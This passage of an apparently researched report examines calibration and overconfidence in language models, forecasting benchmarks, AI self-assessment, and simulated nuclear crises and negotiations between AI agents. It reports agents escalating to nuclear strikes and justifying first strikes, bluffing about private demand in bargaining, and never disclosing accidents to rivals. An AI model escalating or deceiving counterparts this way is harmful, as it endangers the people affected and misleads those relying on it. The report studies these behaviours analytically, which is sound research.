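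*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found a larger loss of calibration on a harder version of the test. Post-training increased the ECE of seven models by factors of 5 to 32. After post-training, ECE fell with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 0.66 for the smallest model to 0.48 for the largest, but rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.33 to 0.45.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer that appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A negotiating system with this bias might trust a forecast of victory more because it had made the forecast itself, though results on exam questions can't establish whether the bias extends to such forecasts.

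The kind of post-training also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were both fairly well calibrated, but calibration was much worse after further training on which of two replies people preferred. Pre-training and imitation use the same prediction loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities, while preference training uses a different loss that does not.

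### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Many recent systems learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B through such training. The model's reasoning became more accurate, but its average confidence on problems from a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error on one measure rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

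*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) explains why more training of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning strengthens the best of a model's attempts. If nearly all the attempts end with more than 99% confidence, there is no well-calibrated attempt to strengthen. In this study, training on example answers produced models that were less accurate but much better calibrated than those trained with reinforcement learning.

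Reasoning at length before answering can nevertheless make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that in 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure than similar models that answer directly. One possible reason is that signs of difficulty during reasoning can lower the confidence a model states. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that when models reasoned for longer, they were right less often but also stated less confidence, especially DeepSeek-R1.

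*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that asking models to review their reasoning critically improved the calibration of some but made Anthropic's Claude more overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that extended reasoning worsened calibration on forecasts of real events.

Confidence can also be measured by how often a model's sampled answers agree. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason about school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many of the samples often gave a different answer. By this measure the models were underconfident. Their explanation of calibration requires a model to be able to predict its own answer in advance, and reasoning makes that harder.

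### The newest commercial models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. Larger models and those allowed more reasoning generally had better Brier scores, and two models did better than the human tester. But newer models were not always better calibrated, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated guesser would.

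Calibration improved more sharply on one task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had models judge whether portraits were real. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. It was also 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 7.8 for the best June model.

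In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 83.8%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.027. Many other models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave high confidence to almost everything. But ConfidenceBench found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question it tested, so a model can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another.

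*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies. The models gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence above 80% in 120 of them. None declined to answer. When OpenAI's model stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged about 98%, and it was right about 82% of the time.

Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items, Gemini 3 Pro's measured calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points, and from 74 to 45 on the corrected items alone.

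### Whether the information is still there

A model may state badly scaled probabilities and still rank its answers well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), rescaling the probabilities of four models that had no special training lowered their Brier scores by 0.08 to 0.10 but hardly changed how well they separated true from false. The rescaling required labelled examples from the same subject, so it wouldn't be available for a new kind of question.

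*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to correct a post-trained model's confidence using the probabilities of a pre-trained model, without an answer key. On medical exam questions, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 0.217 to 0.041, about as low as a similar correction fitted to the right answers achieved. Post-training therefore seems to distort a model's confidence more than it destroys what the model has learned about its uncertainty.

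These results support the assumption that capability makes calibration possible, but they also show that a capable model may not give calibrated answers unless someone corrects it or trains it to.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward models for guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows half the answers on an exam and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the others. It scores 50% if it admits ignorance on those and 60% on average if it guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give it partial credit.

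One proposal is to tell models to answer only if they are more than a fraction t confident, and to give 1 point for each correct answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Answering then has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points for a model that is 95% sure, and −7 points for a model that is 20% sure.

This explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess and honestly report 20% confidence without losing points on a test that ignores confidence. But such a test also gives developers no reason to preserve calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this argument on the grounds that developers train for what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. Some post-training also rewards overconfidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding that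 the automated judges used in post-training often prefer confident replies, whether or not the replies are right.

Calibrated models would still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

### Training models to state honest confidence

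In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues train a model to give both an answer and a confidence q, and reward the two together. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, and in its simplest form is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is p, the average deduction is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

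A model trained on squared error has the lowest average loss when its reported confidence equals its true chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if it reports 70% confidence and 0.27 if it reports 95%. Models trained this way less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

The method does not always work easily. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. After 437 training steps with little tuning of the method, the model's average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers then trained the same model to state a confidence derived from its own internal activity, and its ECE on similar questions fell to 0.031.

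*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests why rewards can fail. A model that almost always states high confidence rarely tries anything else, so it has little chance to learn that a lower figure would earn a higher reward. Teaching the model to use a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Improving calibration may reduce accuracy, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found for several existing methods, though *RL-ARC* (2026) aims to avoid a substantial loss.

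Developers can also reward a model for admitting uncertainty. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B earned the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a right answer. It then declined 55% of the questions in one trivia test, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

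### Acting on the stated probability

A system with calibrated beliefs can still act as if it held different ones. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a game with hidden information, points out that a model may also act consistently on badly calibrated beliefs.

Bargaining can fail when a side acts on a different probability from the one it states. Suppose A and B each state that A has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 0.1 of the stakes by fighting. Each should then accept any share of at least 0.4. But if A bargains as though its chance were 75%, it demands at least 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 B would concede. A test of A's stated probabilities would not detect this error.

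*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models answer less readily when the penalty for mistakes is higher. The models could express uncertainty, but they kept answering as the penalty rose. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, a model that is 60% confident loses 3 points on average by answering, and it could avoid this loss by declining.

Stated confidence is somewhat related to behaviour. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. The part of their stated confidence that answer probabilities did not explain still predicted this decision, but was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*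 (2026) found that answer probabilities and stated confidence, which were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), each helped to predict when four models would abstain. A model may therefore act on some internal sense of confidence without adjusting properly to how bad a mistake would be.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability at which models switch actions. The models' choices varied systematically, as if they had degrees of belief, and for capable models the probabilities they reported were informative about those beliefs. But the models did not necessarily apply the decision rule in their instructions to the probability they reported. Strict consistency may be an unrealistic standard for any real agent, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests that allow for some randomness in choices.

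### Extrapolating to far more capable agents

The evidence doesn't show that calibration simply improves with capability, so we can't extend a trend and expect superintelligences to be nearly perfectly calibrated. Base models with a billion parameters can be well calibrated, while much more capable post-trained models can be badly overconfident. Rewards during training explain much of this difference, so a forecast for a superintelligence depends on how developers train it or whether it corrects itself. Still, the stated confidence of larger and newer models is often better calibrated, and developers now have methods that can improve it further.

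Overconfidence in answers also need not lead to war. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 70%, but both sides are 95% sure that A will win. If war costs each side 5% of the stakes, both would accept any deal that gives A between 90% and 100% of them. B concedes more than its true chances justify, but the two need not fight. If each side is instead 95% sure of its own victory, no deal exists unless war costs the two together at least 90% of the stakes. Ordinary calibration tests do not distinguish these cases, because they rarely ask two models to estimate their chances against each other.

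The necessary precision is also hard to test. Even Claude Opus 4.6's ECE of 0.027, if all of that error favoured the model's own side, would exceed the one-point error that still leaves room for a settlement when war costs each side a hundredth of the stakes. With 200 questions, as in ConfidenceBench, chance alone typically moves a model's measured accuracy by about three percentage points. Detecting a one-point error near even odds would take roughly 10,000 questions. There will never be that many wars between superintelligences, so testers would have to use other kinds of questions and assume that the calibration carries over.

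## Measurements on unfamiliar questions and self-assessment

A crisis would test the assumption that calibration carries over, because it might involve events unlike any in an agent's training data and would require the agent to judge its own chances. Researchers have tested language models on both unfamiliar questions and predictions of their own success. The best systems now forecast world events about as well as expert humans, but models tested up to early 2026 badly overestimated their own abilities.

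### When the questions change

Distribution shift happens when people use a system on cases unlike those in its training or tests. Suppose a model is 80% confident whenever a question looks familiar, and it answers 80% of the familiar-looking test questions correctly. Its calibration error on those questions is zero. If it then gets half right on a set of harder questions with the same familiar wording, it is still 80% confident, and its calibration error is 30 percentage points.

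*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of how well methods for estimating uncertainty handle such shifts in classification problems. Researchers now cite it as a warning that confidence estimates that are reliable on familiar data may not be reliable on new data. *CALIBER* (2026) examines this in language models trained on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On graduate-level science questions and trivia, these models were also better calibrated than models trained to state their confidence only once, so some of the benefit carried over. But their confidence still did not match their accuracy, and the paper concludes that calibration on unfamiliar questions remains challenging.

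Question difficulty alone can make a model poorly calibrated. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A model could therefore have good average calibration on a mix of easy and hard questions while being overconfident on every hard one, and predicting who would win a war between two closely matched superintelligences is probably hard.

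Developers can correct a model's confidence using questions with known answers, but the correction may not work on other kinds of questions. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of a correction worked well on questions like those it was fitted to, but was worse than no correction on a different area of mathematics. Another version did better, reducing the error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's success from its internal activity. The probes worked reasonably well on new questions in the same field but not consistently in other fields.

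A model can also lose the ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On biomedical questions much harder than those used for calibration, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Rescaling the confidence figures can't fix this, because it leaves the answers in the same order.

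### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts are a good test of unfamiliar questions if nobody knows the answers yet. Testing a model on past events is less reliable because the outcomes may appear in its training data or search results. Asking it to ignore what it knows does not work well either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study in which the Brier scores of models pretending not to know the answers differed by 52% from those of models that did not know them.

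*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted. At the time, language models did worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

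That comparison has weaknesses, and the institute acknowledges some of them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. A system can do well on such questions by copying the price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they received, and that none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

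Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with a team of its top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
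| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring 2026 result is based on 99 questions, and the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. When Metaculus ranked the Pros and bots individually by total score, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot.

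On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup is open to people and bots, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Forecasts over several years remain largely untested. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company considers recent cups more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI agents are now close to skilled humans but sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

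If two rivals can both buy good forecasts cheaply, they may disagree less about the odds of a war. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government. Two governments that gave the same system the same public facts would get much the same odds, although each might add its own secret information.

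### Calibration and war in the forecasting results

These rankings use overall accuracy, which combines calibration with detailed knowledge, but the Metaculus review also gives one figure for calibration. Rescaling the bots' probabilities using known outcomes lowered their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two earlier tournaments. Rescaling can remove only calibration errors, so the original probabilities typically missed the true frequencies by at least about 13 percentage points, the square root of 0.016. This figure doesn't show whether the bots have since become better calibrated, or whether their errors would favour one side of a conflict.

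The published results do not show how well these systems forecast war. ForecastBench takes some questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts, but the institute's announcement combines them with questions about share prices and economic statistics. Metaculus asks about geopolitics and nuclear risk but breaks down its results only by question format. Good Judgment also complains that ForecastBench includes questions like whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, rather than questions about the new geopolitical situations that governments care about.

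Outdated training data is a further problem for a system that must forecast a new kind of war. The Metaculus review cites a test on four years of past events, in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% as their training data aged. Giving the models current news reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

"Who would win if we fought?" is also a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about what AI forecasters can't yet do, gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before the post, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters. Conditional questions about war are especially hard to check,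 since no one finds out who would have won when a dispute is settled. The wars that do happen may also mislead, because if A fights only when it has an advantage, its record of victories overstates its chances in the wars it avoided.

### Predicting one's own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

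In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1, and Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model would succeed on half of them. After eight contracts, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. Eight results are weak evidence, so this is not clearly misperception. An agent whose initial estimate of 80% was as firm as if it rested on ten earlier results should lower it only to 67% after four successes and four failures. But GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimate, which is harder to justify.

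The models largely acted in line with their stated probabilities, unlike the models in an earlier test, which kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose. They were also risk-averse, so a small loss of confidence could make them much more cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began declining about half the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. In a dispute, risk aversion would offset some overconfidence, because a risk-averse side will accept a settlement worth somewhat less than it expects to get from war.

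In the third experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks and estimated their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length were no better than the others at predicting their success.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied three newer models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated whether the first would succeed.

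| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work began | Estimate after reviewing the finished work | Estimate after looking for bugs in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Telling the copy to look for bugs reduced the error, but the estimates were still at least 20 points too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad work, so it did little to help the model identify which attempts had failed.

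Estimates made during the work were also uninformative. When a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged work in progress, its average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate. The estimate fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident, perhaps because they were judging work they were still doing themselves.

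One possible cause of overconfidence is a preference for one's own work, like the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on exam questions. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own programs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's programs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of programs, so this preference can't explain most of the error.

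Models may also have better information about their chances of success than their stated confidence reflects. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which covered 12 models and 38 tasks, a model's ratings of its own ability and of the effort a task would take predicted success better than its stated confidence did.

Training can reduce the error. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used a Brier-score reward to train a small model to predict at each step whether its whole attempt would succeed. In a text game about household tasks, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate stayed about the same. The trained model could recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. The method requires many attempts with known results, which an agent could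 get from exercises and simulations but hardly from wars.

### What such errors would do to a settlement

The disagreement condition shows how much errors of this size could matter. If A and B each overrate their own chance of winning by e, the bargaining range shrinks by 2e, as long as neither estimate would exceed 100%. The table shows the range that remains if both sides make the same error.

| Overestimate by each side | Source of the figure | Range left if war costs each side 0.01 of the stakes | Range left if it costs each 0.10 | Range left if it costs each 0.40 |
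|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Assumed | None | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 13 points | Uncorrected Metaculus bots, if every error favoured their own side | None | None | 0.54 |
| 20 points | Claude Opus 4.5 after looking for bugs | None | None | 0.40 |
| 35 points | GPT-5.2-Codex before the work began | None | None | 0.10 |

At the lowest cost in the table, overestimates of just over one point by both sides are enough to rule out every settlement. At the highest cost, it takes overestimates of more than 40 points.

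No model in the studies above was asked to estimate its chance of beating an opponent, so these calculations are only an illustration. Unlike success on a programming task, which depends on the model's own ability, the outcome of a war depends on how the two sides compare. An agent that overrates AI systems in general would also overrate its rival, so its estimate of the odds might be about right.

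Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, give some reason to expect this. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six sets. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard, but differences in their confidence were of almost no use in predicting which model would do better. Their self-assessments seemed to reflect what language models can do in general, and little about their own particular strengths.

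Two rivals like that might each give itself an even chance of winning a war, although one was much stronger. The stronger would then accept less than it could have won, and there would be no war. But if each judged whether its own plan of attack would work, as the models in these studies judged their own programs, both might conclude that it probably would.

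## Experiments with AI agents in simulated crises and negotiations

In the self-assessment tests, researchers asked models only about their own work. In other experiments, AI agents face each other in simulated crises or bargain over goods and money. Researchers can see whether the agents fight or settle, and sometimes what each expected the other to do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one language model at a time played all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, now several generations old, escalated in some form, and most did so even in a scenario that began without any conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear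 weapons. Some agents justified a first strike in their written reasoning. But the experiment did not compare the agents' forecasts of a rival's moves with what the rival did, so it can't show whether misperception caused the escalation.

### Forecasts and moves in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded such forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

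Each turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own forecasting ability and the rival's credibility.
2. It forecast which option the rival would choose, with high, medium or low confidence.
3. It announced a move and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. They saw a description of each option but not the value Payne had assigned to it. Complete surrender had a value of −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the option with the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values, and a large enough lead won the game.

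| Model | Average distance between forecast and move | Average direction of the error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2's forecasts underestimated how aggressive its rivals would be, and Gemini's overestimated it. In one passage Payne says the average distances come from the games without deadlines, but they summarize about 650 forecasts, roughly two for each of the 329 turns, so they probably cover all the games.

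The scale makes these figures hard to interpret. All the conventional options lie between 0 and 100, so a forecast of limited border probes (50) counts as within 50 points whether the rival withdrew its troops or started an all-out conventional war. Most neighbouring nuclear options are 100 points or more apart, so a nuclear forecast that is off by one step usually counts as a miss. The models also faced different opponents, and calm ones are easier to predict. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts came from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

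Payne also describes individual forecasts that went badly wrong:

| Game and turn | Forecast | What the rival chose |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff, turn 2 | GPT-5.2 expected limited probes (50) | Claude moved nuclear weapons forward (175) |
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude expected a major conventional attack (80) | GPT-5.2 made a limited nuclear strike (450) |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude expected a nuclear demonstration (250) | GPT-5.2 threatened major cities (850) |
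| First-strike crisis, turn 5 | Gemini expected a nuclear threat (350) | GPT-5.2 gave a final nuclear warning (950) |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini expected all-out conventional war (100) | GPT-5.2 made several nuclear strikes (725) |

In each of the last two games, a random accident built into the simulation then raised GPT-5.2's move to strategic nuclear war. Payne describes these escalations as GPT-5.2's own choices in some notes but attributes them to accidents in the main text.

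GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it did, so its rivals had some reason to expect restraint. But they also knew the deadline and had noticed the danger. Before the threat against its cities, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Payne concludes that the models recognized such warnings but didn't build them into their forecasts, which would be misperception. However, each forecast named only one option. If Claude thought a demonstration was 50% likely and a threat against cities 30% likely, it would have been right to forecast a demonstration. The evidence of misperception is stronger for GPT-5.2, because Payne found that it kept expecting restraint even as contrary evidence accumulated.

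### What the crises can show about causes

Payne's game can measure errors about a rival's next move, but it can't show that those errors caused the fighting. One side's gain in territory is always the other's loss, and the two sides cannot agree to split the territory and end the game, so there is no bargaining range for misperception to remove. In the resource race, whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins everything, which makes the prize indivisible. Neither side has to do what it announces, either. A well-informed player that wants to win therefore has reason to escalate.

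The accidents gave players private information. At nuclear levels, a move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more aggressive than the player intended, and only that player knew when this happened, as it did on 46 turns. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their rivals about accidents, but none ever did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Accidents may also have inflated the measured forecasting errors, since nobody could have foreseen them.

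An experimenter could test the disagreement condition by letting the two sides divide the territory by binding agreement at any time and asking each side before every turn to estimate its chance of winning. Any fight that broke out while the two estimates added up to 1 would need another explanation, such as incompatible demands.

### How far to trust the simulations

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with statistical confidence. It is also impossible to separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. This matters because GPT-5.2 played so differently with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The value of its average move rose from 78 to 200.

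The prompts encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Rivera and colleagues likewise warn that the details of their prompts probably affected their agents' behavior.

The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals include accidental escalations. Of the three moves that reached strategic nuclear war, only Gemini's was deliberate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve far more than restraint. They also argue that such games reveal little about human leaders, but this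 limitation matters less for a report about AI agents. Payne's study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

The models had nothing real to lose and may have known it. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real-world consequences, but the countries were named after colours, which strongly suggests an invented world. A model that recognizes a game may use nuclear weapons more freely than it would in reality, or it may behave better because it suspects a test. Either way, we would learn little about its forecasts of a rival in a real crisis.

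### Negotiations in which both sides could gain

Unlike Payne's game, negotiation experiments often include a deal that is better for both sides than no deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain as buyers and sellers. The seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and without a deal both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low.

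When copies of the same model bargained with each other, 1.1% of 2,160 negotiations failed. The failure rate was 3.2% for the weakest group of models, 0.1% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The strongest models from the three companies also reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations with one another. In an earlier experiment, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), most models made deals more often with opponents from the same series.

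Other experiments had many more failures. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) counts negotiations between agents that ended without a deal although an acceptable one existed. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulates negotiations with models from four families, some with an added component called a ledger. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports what researchers found in the transcripts of a small model's supposed failures.

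| Study | Negotiations that failed | What changed the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | 1.1% | Stronger models failed less |
| *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* | 42% to 70% | The format of the agents' messages |
| *Diversity Without Fidelity* | 314 of 315 without the ledger, 39 of 180 with it | The ledger |
| *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* | 3 of 30 recorded, about 1 of 30 after reading | Software had missed two agreements |

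The set-up of an experiment seems to affect the failure rate more than the model does. *Diversity Without Fidelity* found that turning on the models' reasoning mode did not change the failure rate. Even with the ledger, GPT-5.2 reached agreement less reliably than the older GPT-4.1. A high failure rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often the same agents would fail in another.

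### Wrong beliefs, bluffs and rigid demands

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the AI models usually reached a deal, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Ideally rational agents would take 1.25 when the buyer has the same private information. Because this comparison already allows for the private information, the extra delay must come from how the models bargained. Each further round reduced the value of a deal by a factor that both sides knew. The strongest models found better deals than the weakest but took longer to reach them, so after this reduction both groups kept about 65% of the possible value, compared with 96% for rational agents.

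Some of the delay came from holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out for 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and it earned more. There were also signs of bluffing. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning and found that buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand in about 14% of cases on average, while buyers with low demand pretended to have high demand in about 1%. But buyers did not bluff more when, in theory, they had more reason to. There were only 24 outright failures, too few to say much about their causes.

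The weaker models also made the opposite mistake and accepted deals that lost them money. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest group and never in the strongest. In most of these cases, the buyer overestimated what it would earn from reselling the goods. In a crisis, an agent that similarly misjudged its interests would concede too much rather than start a war.

Two other studies can distinguish wrong beliefs from a failure to use correct ones. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this accurately and early but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Requiring the agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

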